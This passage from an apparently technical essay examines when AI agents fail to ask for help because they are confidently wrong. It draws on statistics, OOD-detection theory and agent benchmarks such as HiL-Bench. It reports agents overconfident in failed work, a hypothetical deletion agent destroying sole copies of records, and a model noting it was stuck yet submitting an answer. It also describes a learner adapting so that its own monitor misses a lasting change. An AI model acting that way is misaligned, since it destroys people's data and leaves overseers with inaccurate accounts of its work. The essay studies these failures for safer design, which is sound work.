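1. The action is the best one according to those beliefs, counting both its immediate payoff and whatever the agent expects to learn from it.
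2. What the agent then observes, in the world as it really is, leaves those beliefs unchanged.

In one example of a lasting error, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe expects a payoff of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. The sun rises after each ritual, as both the tribe's model and the true model predict. Skipping the ritual once would refute the tribe's model, but the tribe is certain of what would happen and so sees nothing to learn from trying.

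The other example is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the snakes to disappear, for a payoff of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. Local people breed cobras to collect the money, some escape, and the population doubles. The governor cannot explain his payoff of −5 with his model, so he revises the model and withdraws the bounty.

The governor and the tribe were both completely certain of their models. The governor discovered his error because his model wrongly predicted the result of the action he preferred. The tribe's model correctly predicted the result of performing the ritual, so performing it did not reveal the error. Whether the deletion agent discovers its error depends on what follows a deletion. It will find out if an owner promptly complains and it reads the complaint, but if nobody misses the records for a year, the error will stay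 in place, as the tribe's did. Asking would reveal the error at once, but the agent believes asking isn't worthwhile, just as the tribe believes it shouldn't skip the ritual.

The governor's recovery also depends partly on how Halpern and colleagues set up the example. They give each agent a fallback belief for observations that its current beliefs rule out, and the governor's fallback is the true model. An agent without a good fallback could see the surprise and replace one wrong model with another. In the basic version of the theory, an agent never doubts its current beliefs, however many earlier ones it has had to abandon, though they also sketch an agent that suspects its list is incomplete.

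When outcomes are partly random, beliefs may never settle. In a third example, an agent chooses between left and right, and each pays off half the time. The agent considers only two models, both wrong. In one, right pays off 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, and in the other the figures are reversed. If the agent keeps choosing right, it sees a payoff rate of 50 per cent, which matches the second model, so it becomes nearly sure that left is better and switches. It then sees left pay off 50 per cent of the time, which matches the first model, so it switches back. The model that best fits the data depends on which option the agent is choosing, so the agent keeps switching forever.

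### Questions chosen by a wrong model

An agent that does ask may still learn little if it uses the same faulty model to choose its questions. Bayesian experimental design usually chooses the question with the highest expected information gain. This is the average divergence between the agent's current beliefs and those it would hold after the answer, weighted by the model's probability for each answer. For an agent whose only aim is to learn, it serves as the calculated value of asking. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that when the model is wrong, this measure can favour questions that look highly informative but turn out not to be.

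Suppose y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and an agent that assumes a straight line can ask for the value of y at any x in that range. Its uncertainty about the line is always greatest at one end or the other, so it asks only about x = 0 and x = 1. The answers are always 0 and 1, which the line y = x fits exactly, so the agent can never discover the curve by asking more of these questions. The average squared error of this line over the whole range is 1/30. Questions at random positions would lead the agent towards the line y = x − 1/6, which has an average squared error of 1/180, and would also produce answers that clearly miss the line.

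Sloman and colleagues simulated a noisy version of this problem 1,000 times, with 100 questions in each run. When the agent correctly assumed a curve, choosing questions by information gain reduced its prediction error faster than asking at random, though both methods ended at the same error. When it assumed a straight line, choosing by information gain led to worse predictions than asking at random, and the excess error grew as the truth diverged further from the best available line. In this kind of model, even an odd answer doesn't change which question comes next, so the agent could choose all 100 questions in advance.

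Their other experiment is closer to an assistant learning what its user wants. The agent could offer a simulated person any of 200 gambles, each with some chance of a gain and otherwise a loss, and the person accepted or refused. The agent assumed that people maximize expected utility. When this was true, it again learned faster by choosing questions for their information gain than by asking at random. When the simulated person instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which better describes how people choose between gambles, selecting questions by information gain again led to systematically worse predictions than asking at random.

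Assuming noisier answers reduced the damage. In the straight-line simulations, raising the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000 removed the disadvantage of chosen questions. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues kept the original questions and changed only the noise assumption used for learning from the answers. The improvement was almost the same, so it came from less confident predictions, not better questions. However, an agent with a sound model learns less from each answer when it assumes more noise.

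Asking more questions can even increase the error. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, tested an agent that chooses where to measure a signal to find its sources. When the agent's model was wrong, the standard method's prediction error rose slightly as it took more measurements. They split the error into three parts: the gap between the truth and the best available model, which no data can reduce; the gap between that model and the one the agent has learned; and a term for whether the two gaps reinforce or offset each other. Their corrected rule favours questions that are informative, typical of the cases the agent will later face, and likely to make the gaps offset each other. It had the lowest error in all three simulations, ahead of both the standard method and random questions.

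The harm a wrong model does depends on where it is wrong. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, let an agent take 30 measurements to locate two objects. When some measurements were corrupt and the model made no allowance for this, the standard method explored the wrong areas and failed to locate the objects. When the model was only slightly wrong about the noise, the standard method still did well. Their method gives less weight to suspicious measurements, both in choosing questions and in learning from the answers, and it coped better with the corrupt data. But on a task about drug concentrations, it did worse than the standard method when the model was right.

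Barlas and colleagues also tried the rule from Tang and colleagues on the drug task. The rule had come first on a similar task in Tang and colleagues' own test, but here, under a wrong model, its error was much higher than that of the other methods. The two teams measured error differently, which may account for some of the gap. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead proposes choosing the question with the highest worst-case information gain. If there is no limit on how wrong the model might be, the worst case is that answers are unrelated to the quantity of interest, so every question is worth zero. The method therefore needs someone to set a limit on how far the truth may depart from the model.

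## What an agent can detect by testing its own model

A self-assessed trigger is a rule for asking that depends only on the agent's own beliefs, confidence or observations. One such rule is to ask when the calculated value of asking is high enough. This rule misses unknown unknowns because the calculation takes the agent's probabilities as given. An agent can also compare its model's predictions with what it observes, and ask when the two disagree. This can catch an error outside the hypothesis space if the error changes something the agent sees, but it prevents the harm only if the agent sees the change in time.

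### Checking predictions against the data

In a posterior predictive check, a fitted model has to reproduce the data that it was fitted to. Gelman and Shalizi, who follow earlier work by the statisticians George Box (1980) and Donald Rubin (1984), describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Fit the model, which gives a posterior over its hypotheses.
2. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and use it to simulate a data set as large as the real one. Repeat this many times.
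3. Choose a test statistic, a number that summarises a data set and is large when the fit is poor.
4. Find the share of simulated data sets in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data. This share is the p-value, and a very low one counts against the model.

The agent that moved to a busier server read a log of 2,000 deletions with 24 outages. It considered only two outage rates, one in a thousand and one in twenty, and ended up favouring the lower by 565 to 1. The test statistic here is the number of outages. Nearly every simulated log uses the lower rate and has about 2 outages, and the chance of 24 or more at that rate is less than one in a hundred thousand trillion. About one simulated log in 566 uses the higher rate and has around 100 outages. The p-value is therefore about 0.0018, almost all of it from the higher rate, and the agent can reject its model at either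 the 5 or the 1 per cent level. The check reveals the problem because it compares both hypotheses with the log, while the odds of 565 to 1 only compared them with each other.

The choice of statistic matters in this example. If the agent had still been evenly split between the two rates, half of its simulated logs would have had more than 24 outages, and the p-value would have been 0.5, which would not have revealed a problem. A graph of the simulated counts would have shown one cluster near 2 and another near 100, with the real count between them. Gelman and Shalizi recommend graphs over p-values in practice.

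The agent can reject both of its hypotheses without having a third. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by the early twentieth century, physicists knew from anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before relativity or quantum mechanics existed. Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are powerful enough, partly because these checks test a model on the same data it was fitted to. But according to Gelman and Shalizi, everyone in that dispute accepts that such a check can reject a model without a specific alternative. The agent can't learn from a rejection what is true or what an answer would be worth, so somebody has to give it a further rule, such as to ask before every deletion until a person has revised the model.

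Passing a check may mean very little. On the original server, a typical log of 2,000 deletions has 2 outages, which gives a p-value of about 0.6, so the model passes. But those deletions have also destroyed about 40 irreplaceable records, which the outage count doesn't include. The check is not "severe", a term Gelman and Shalizi borrow from the philosopher Deborah Mayo for a test that would probably have found an error if there were one.

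Failing a check can also mean little, because with enough data almost any model fails some test. Gelman and Shalizi therefore favour statistics that are sensitive to errors that would spoil a particular conclusion. Choosing such a statistic takes some foresight, but less than listing the missing state. For example, a count of all complaints from owners, whatever they are about, can reveal lost records even if the designer never thought of that problem.

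### Betting against the model

The agent in that example checked a finished log. If an agent instead repeats an ordinary test after every folder, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each test leads to a much higher rate overall. A test by betting avoids this. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, describes statistical testing as betting. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the model at odds that would be fair if the model were right. If the model is right, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, and the chance of the stake ever reaching C is at most 1/C. This bound is Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses for this purpose. The tester can therefore reject the model at the 5 per cent level once the stake reaches 20, regardless of how many times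 they have checked.

Suppose an agent on the busier server is sure that one deletion in a thousand causes an outage. It multiplies its stake by 10 after each outage and by 0.991 after each quiet deletion. The bet is fair under the model, because 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1, to three decimal places. The true rate is 12 in a thousand, or about one outage every 83 folders. If the outages arrive evenly, the second comes at folder 166 and lifts the stake to

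10² × 0.991¹⁶⁴ ≈ 23

so the agent rejects its model after two outages. Had the model been right, the stake would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of ever getting to 20, even over a million folders.

The agent can place this bet without believing in any rival rate, but the bet favours one kind of error. It would have lost steadily if outages had been rarer than the model predicted. In *There are natural scores*, a comment on Shafer's proposal, Greenland (2021) asks for examples in which the study's aims justify the chosen bet over the many others that the mathematics allows.

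Vladimir Vovk and others have built a version that needs no model of outages. It tests exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the observations is equally likely, which fails if something changes partway through. The tester scores how strange each new case is and finds the share of cases so far that are at least as strange, breaking ties at random. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the data are exchangeable, these shares are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester can then "gamble against the uniform distribution" (*Retrain or not retrain*, 2021). A common bet multiplies the stake by 0.5/√p, where p is the share. Two folders in a row that are each stranger than 99 per cent of the others multiply it by 5 × 5 = 25. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews results that limit how often such tests raise a false alarm.

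This version of the test can detect only changes from the past. If two folders in a hundred were sole copies from the beginning, nothing has changed, so the test won't detect them.

It can also miss a very large change. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) simulates a forecaster who predicts one quantity, y, from another, x. At first both average 0, and y tends to be half of x. The forecaster knows this relationship exactly and scores each case by how probable y is given x. The averages change after 10,000 cases. When both moved to 2, the stake grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When x moved to 20 and y to 10, a much larger shift, the stake shrank, because y was still about half of x and the scores looked the same as before. The paper adds that the forecaster's predictions stay accurate after the larger shift. An agent in the same position can still lose a great deal if its payoff depends on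 something its predictions leave out. A second score, based on distance from the usual averages, detects this particular shift but may miss others. Running several tests at once also requires a stricter threshold for each.

The guarantee about false alarms can fail as well. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasting systems that keep learning after release and monitor their own errors for signs of trouble. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so the outcomes for two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, and the errors are far from exchangeable. In a simulation where the scoring was correct and nothing had changed, the stake crossed the 5 per cent threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when outcomes did not overlap and in 58 or 59 when they did. On five real data streams, it crossed the threshold in all 180 runs, whereas a valid test would average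 at most 9.

Han and colleagues also found that a system can keep its own monitor from detecting a lasting change by adapting to it. Their learner adapted within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal again. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. The deletion agent would have the same problem if it raised its estimated outage rate after each outage and then tested only the updated estimate. Testing a frozen copy of the model keeps the evidence visible for longer.

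### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector scores a single case before the agent acts on it, which makes it attractive as a trigger for asking. The score measures how far the case departs from the training data, and the detector flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold. A designer might set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar cases are not flagged. The score can come from the distance between the model's internal features for this case and those for its training cases, from the model's confidence in its answer, or from the probability that a separate model of the training data assigns to the input.

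Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether a case comes from outside the training distribution. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. Given one picture from a familiar class and one of a dog, the detector ranked the dog as more unusual only 53.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50. The classifier had never needed features that separate dogs from cats. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of novelty, since a model can be unsure about a familiar picture that shows two objects and sure about an unfamiliar one.

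Some obvious fixes also had limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, and added an "anything else" class with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It recognised bottles and cans as something else but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters became less useful as familiar data accumulated, because that uncertainty shrinks whether or not unfamiliar cases exist. A more accurate model of the training data did not always make a better detector either. Such a model estimates how probable an input is among familiar cases, but detection requires comparing that with the input's probability among unfamiliar cases, which can't be learned from the training data.

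Larger models trained on more varied data detect more unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues estimated the limit of this improvement by training a simple classifier on the model's features to separate pictures labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Given one picture of each kind from a hard test set, the classifier rated the familiar one as stranger more than 5 per cent of the time, even with the largest model they tried. A more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better, but no real detector gets labelled examples of what it is supposed to find.

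It is also hard to know how good a detector is. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes one for text, notes as a limitation that success on particular data sets may not show a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, since most possible ones remain untested. It adds that the training data for large language models are often secret and so broad that researchers struggle to find anything outside them.

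### Two worlds that look alike

Better tests can go only so far. Take a harmless world and a harmful one, and let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities they give to everything the agent might see before it acts, including its logs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event:

d = max over events A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

It is 0 if the worlds look the same to the agent and 1 if some observation settles which world it is in. A trigger's false-alarm rate is how often it asks in the harmless world, and its miss rate is how often it fails to ask in the harmful one. For any trigger at all,

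false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − d

The proof is short:

1. Let A be the set of observations on which the trigger asks. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A) and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(A).
2. The two add up to 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)].
3. By the definition of d, the difference in brackets is at most d, so the sum is at least 1 − d.

If the trigger also uses a random draw, each possible draw determines a set A. The bound holds for every such set, so it also holds on average over the draws.

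In the deletion example, if a duplicate folder looks exactly like one that is the only copy, d = 0 and the two rates add up to 1. A trigger that catches 98 per cent of the sole copies must then also ask about 98 per cent of the duplicates. In a thousand folders, that means about 959 unnecessary questions. Neither a wider prior nor a larger model can change this, because the bound doesn't depend on what the agent believes or how it calculates. Any confidence or novelty score is computed from the observations, so a trigger based on it still asks on some set A.

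A partial trace helps more. Suppose 60 per cent of sole copies are in an old file format, compared with 5 per cent of ordinary copies, and nothing else distinguishes them. Then d = 0.55. A trigger that asks about old formats has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a miss rate of 0.40, which add up to 0.45, the minimum the bound allows. In a thousand folders, it saves 12 of the 20 sole copies and asks 49 unnecessary questions about ordinary copies.

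To catch 98 per cent, the agent must ask about every old format and, since nothing distinguishes the rest, about 95 per cent of those too. This brings the false-alarm rate to 0.95, whereas the bound alone would permit 0.43. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) explains that the bound is so loose here because it depends only on the sum of the two rates and does not reflect how hard it is to make one of them very small.

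| Trigger | Sole copies caught, of 20 | Copies asked about, of 979 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about old formats | 12 | 49 |
| Asks about old formats and 95 per cent of the rest | 19.6 | 932 |
| Asks about 98 per cent of folders at random | 19.6 | 959 |

More observations increase d when the worlds differ in something the agent records. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a two-world argument of this type, citing Le Cam's inequality, for customers who want to know whether a provider has altered a language model. In its example, the original model returns either of two tokens (pieces of text), and the altered one always returns the same token. If the original returns each token half the time, the probability that it returns the altered model's token ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, so ten replies make d about 0.999.

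The agent's log of outages accumulates evidence in the same way. It can help the agent distinguish a server where 1 deletion in 1,000 causes an outage from one where 12 in 1,000 do. After 100 deletions, d is about 0.61, and the best trigger, which fires if there has been any outage, has a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent and a miss rate of about 30 per cent. After 2,000 deletions, the agent can use a trigger that fires if there have been at least eight outages, and both rates fall to about one in a thousand or less. For sole copies that look like duplicates and leave no trace in the log, d remains 0 after any number of folders.

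### Learning to recognise what the data never contained

The two-world bound assumes a designer who knows both worlds and can choose the best trigger for telling them apart. An agent with an unknown unknown has data only from the harmless world. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether any learning method can succeed with only that kind of data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

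Fang and colleagues study a learner that sees only familiar cases and then has to label new cases as familiar or not. They call detection learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration. They prove that this is impossible if every combination is allowed, because familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. An input that could be either is best treated as unfamiliar if unfamiliar cases are common, and as familiar if they are rare. The training data contain no unfamiliar cases, so the learner can't use them to estimate how common those cases are.

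Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In that case d is 1, and a designer who knew both sets could separate them perfectly. But Fang and colleagues show that a learner choosing among the rules a fully connected neural network can represent still succeeds only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A computer's inputs are technically always finite in number, though the learner can then succeed by memorising every familiar one and flagging the rest, which is infeasible for data as varied as images or folders. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

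Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made the task easier by letting the learner use any rule and letting the amount of data it needs depend on the case. Detection was still unlearnable when the only assumption was that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample fits infinitely many accounts of what is familiar, and these accounts disagree about inputs the learner has not yet seen.

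Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable under further assumptions, for example if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones. The learner accepts anything within that distance of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. They get similar results if the probabilities of familiar or unfamiliar inputs vary smoothly enough. They suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because these happen to have such properties.

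The learner cannot confirm these assumptions from familiar data, so someone has to supply them. In the deletion example, the assumption about distance is false, because a file that is the only copy but looks just like a duplicate is at distance zero from the familiar data.

### When the evidence arrives

Whether testing prevents harm depends on whether the error leaves a trace before the agent acts. On the busier server, the agent could read the log of earlier outages before deleting anything. It could also see in advance that a file format is old. In such cases, a self-assessed trigger can catch an error outside the hypothesis space in time. The designer mainly has to choose which statistic to watch and how many false alarms to accept.

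The agent can detect other errors only after they cause damage. Suppose the agent's model rules out complaints about lost records. One complaint refutes it, and a test that checks for complaints will make the agent ask from then on. If owners complain at once, the agent loses one record. If they take a year to notice and the agent deletes a thousand folders a month, it will have destroyed about 240 sole copies before the first complaint arrives. Testing limits how often such an error recurs, so it is most useful where each loss is small and feedback is quick. It does not protect against a single irreversible mistake.

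Some errors never affect anything the agent observes. The owner of the lost records may have died, or complaints may go to an office that doesn't pass them on. In either case, d is 0 before the deletion, and the data after it also match the model. A trigger based on the agent's own assessment can't catch the error without making the agent ask just as often when nothing is wrong. The agent needs information from another source, such as the owner or a system with access to the backups.

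Whether an agent detects an error depends partly on what it checks and what data it keeps. It could search the backups for a second copy of each folder, and a complete search would raise d from 0 to 1. But an agent that is sure every folder is either a copy or in use expects to gain almost nothing from that search, or from storing requests to restore lost records. A designer can require it to store those requests anyway and compare them with a frozen copy of its model. That model predicts no requests, so the first one would refute it, even though the outage log showed nothing wrong.

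## Measuring whether an agent asks when it is confidently wrong

An agent can't count its own confident errors, because it believes each one is correct. A tester who knows the right answers can count them before anyone relies on the agent. This test works whatever rule the agent uses to decide when to ask, because it depends only on what the agent did and how sure it was. Several studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 measure some of what this test needs, but none measures all of it.

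### A test with known answers

The tester has to find out what the agent believed, what it did, and what an answer would have changed:

1. Collect cases whose right answers the tester knows, ideally a random sample of real past work. A random sample can include kinds of case that nobody thought to list.
2. Run the agent on each case with the option to ask, and record whether it asks.
3. Run it again without that option, and record which action it takes and how confident it is that the action is right.
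4. Mark the cases in which a true answer would have improved the action, work out the gain, and note which of them are missed questions.
5. Decide what level of confidence counts as high before looking at the results. Among the errors above that level, report the share that were missed questions and the payoff they lost.
6. Report the unnecessary questions as well, because an agent that always asks misses nothing.

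The runs are separate because requesting a confidence figure may make an agent less confident and so more likely to ask.

Some agents ask exactly when their confidence falls below a threshold. Such an agent never asks above the threshold, so every harmful error there is a missed question, and the test measures how many of these errors there are and how much harm they do. If the agent also asks for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar input or a random draw, it can miss a smaller share of these questions.

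Evaluations often report average calibration instead, usually as the expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups cases by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An agent can score zero, the best possible result, and still fail to ask in every case where its error does serious harm.

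Suppose a tester takes 2,000 folders from the deletion example. The agent still lists only two possibilities, "copy" and "in use". Half the folders look ordinary, and the agent is 99 per cent sure that each of these is a copy. The other half show some recent activity, and the agent is 97 per cent sure that each of those is a copy.

| | Ordinary folders | Recently active folders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's confidence in "copy" | 0.99 | 0.97 |
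| Copies | 990 | 970 |
| In use | 0 | 30 |
| Only copy | 10 | 0 |
| Calculated value of asking | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| Folders the agent asks about | 0 | 1,000 |
| Missed questions | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff lost through missed questions | 10,060 | 0 |

The agent's confidence matches the share of copies exactly in both groups, so its calibration error is zero. It also asks about 30 of the 40 folders it would otherwise have wrongly deleted, or 75 per cent, but those questions save only 2,880 in total. The agent deletes all ten sole copies, at a loss of 10,060, because it assigns its one per cent of doubt to folders in use and so values an answer at just under the asking cost of 1.

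Separating errors by confidence and weighting them by loss will reveal the problem, but the tester needs enough confident errors to count. If a new version of the agent asked about all ten sole copies, it could still fail to ask in as many as 26 per cent of such cases, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, the tester needs 59 confident errors, and the agent must ask about every one. If one ordinary folder in a hundred produces such an error, that takes about 5,900 folders. Planting difficult cases reduces the number of folders needed, but it makes errors look more common than they are, so the tester should still count unnecessary questions on an unaltered sample. Planted cases also contain only the kinds of error the tester thought of.

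Ashley Meyer and colleagues ran a test much like this on doctors in 2013. In it, 118 physicians diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder, and recorded their confidence in each diagnosis (*Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy*, Medical Xpress, 2013). They were right on 55.3 per cent of the easier cases and 5.8 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10 (*Study: Physician Confidence Not Linked to Diagnostic Accuracy*, Becker's Hospital Review). More confident physicians requested fewer additional tests.

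The physicians requested more reference materials for the harder cases. But *Bold and Wrong*, an article that quotes Meyer's co-author Hardeep Singh, reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations for those cases. These averages and correlations suggest that confident doctors ask for less help whether or not they are right, but they don't show how often doctors requested nothing when they were confident in a wrong diagnosis.

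### Tasks with missing information

HiL-Bench, a benchmark from Scale AI, is the most direct test of whether AI agents ask for clarification. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 programming tasks and 150 tasks that require an SQL database query, and had annotators put three to five gaps into each, 1,131 in total. In 42 per cent of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. For example, one task requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another 36 per cent are ambiguous requests, and the remaining 22 per cent are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

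The agent has a tool, ask_human, that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information, and otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues then calculate

question precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

gap recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

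Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of question precision, the share of questions that resolve a gap, and gap recall, the share of gaps resolved. An agent therefore can't score well just by asking many questions. If it resolves four gaps out of five but asks fifty questions, it scores only 14.5 per cent. The share of missed questions is one minus the gap recall.

Trinh and colleagues also checked that the missing information affects whether models succeed. Without the tool, the models they used for checking had to pass a task no more than 5 per cent of the time. With all the missing information supplied, at least one model had to pass close to 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts. The figures come from the paper's results table, and its running text gives slightly different best scores.

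| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gap recall | Question precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
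| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in tasks solved is steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. If an agent finds 61 per cent of gaps, each independently, it will find all four gaps in a typical task only about one time in seven. Gap recall, the share of gaps found, is therefore a better guide to how often a model fails to ask a question it should. GPT-5.3-Codex missed 86 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks, and no model found as many as half of the gaps in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues think gaps are harder to find in programming tasks because the models know so many common patterns that they fill a gap with a plausible guess.

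An agent may fail to ask because it holds a wrong belief or because it doesn't act on a doubt it already has. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify over 3,600 failed runs. On the database tasks, a wrong belief caused between 76 and 88 per cent of the GPT models' failures in reasoning, and giving them the tool barely changed the pattern. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better estimates of its own uncertainty would not help an agent that ignores its doubts. HiL-Bench records no confidence figures, so its recall scores combine the two causes.

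Newer models do considerably better. On the public leaderboard at Scale Labs, the company's evaluation site, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32, with margins of error of four to five points. These scores are higher than those of any model in the original table on either of the benchmark's two headline measures, Ask-F1 and the share of tasks solved. Scale Labs also reports that models still score consistently higher on the database tasks than on the programming tasks.

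Training can also improve the skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less.

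However, HiL-Bench tests only for gaps in the task description, where something the agent needs is missing, unclear or contradictory. An agent can often discover these gaps by working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the written request and not the database, its recall fell from 61 to 11 per cent, so it found most of the gaps by comparing the request with the database. The deletion agent has no such clue, because its instructions are complete, its files look normal, and the mistake is in its own list of what a folder can be. An agent could score 100 per cent on HiL-Bench and still delete every sole copy. Every task also contains at least three gaps, so the results don't show how often an agent would interrupt someone whose request was already complete.

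### Confidence in work that fails

Other studies have measured an agent's confidence without giving it anyone to ask. Their results show what would happen if an agent used its confidence to decide whether to ask. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each result, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the probability that it was correct. The average estimate was 73 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, against a true success rate of 35 per cent; 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, against 22 per cent; and 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27 per cent.

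Overconfidence in failed work was more common than underconfidence in successful work. Across all the models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed work were at least 0.7, while only 11 per cent of those for successful work were below 0.3. In the ordinary review, the figure for failed work was 72 per cent, so a rule that called in a person only when confidence fell below 0.7 would have let through that share of the failures.

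Recalibration can correct an agent's average confidence without making it better at telling its successes from its failures. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability. The expected calibration error fell to 0.01, close to perfect. But the curve keeps the cases in the same order, and that order was a poor guide to which ones would succeed. The AUROC, a common measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three models scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. After the correction, nearly every piece of work gets a probability near the actual success rate of 35 per cent. These probabilities can show that a person should check nearly all of the work, but they don't help to pick out the failures.

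More information did not reliably help either. The models' estimates before they started work separated successes from failures slightly better than their estimates after they saw the finished work, though the difference could be due to chance. During the work, confidence fell in 71 per cent of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97 per cent of Claude's, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence fell would therefore have asked in both successful and failed runs.

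Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs worked better, cutting the share of failed work rated at 0.7 or above from 72 to 45 per cent. In one failed task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 per cent chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would discard the new field and gave the fix 25 per cent. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered confidence more on failed work than on successful work, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence equally on both, which recalibration can do with less compute.

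These estimates concern whole tasks, but to ask in time, an agent needs a warning at the step where it goes wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence at each step in ALFWorld, a simulated household with a built-in planner that can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. A step counts as an error if it increases that distance. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted hundreds of tasks with up to 50 steps each and stated their confidence in every step.

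In runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, average stated confidence was 0.856 for Qwen and 0.844 for Llama. In about six runs out of ten, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than one in ten went on to complete the task, largely because the agent had used up too many steps.

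On average over all steps, both models were *under*confident. Llama's steps were right about 96 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points lower, at roughly 0.84. Its confidence was no different at its first error, when a question would have been most useful. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the model was too cautious, and might lower the confidence level below which it asks.

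The same experiments show that averages over a whole run can mislead. In one, another Qwen model answered 300 questions that required several searches, and after each step estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. The overall calibration error was a moderate 0.125, but the estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A correction fitted to all the steps together reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Step 5 of the test procedure is therefore less likely to mislead if the tester also measures early and late errors separately.

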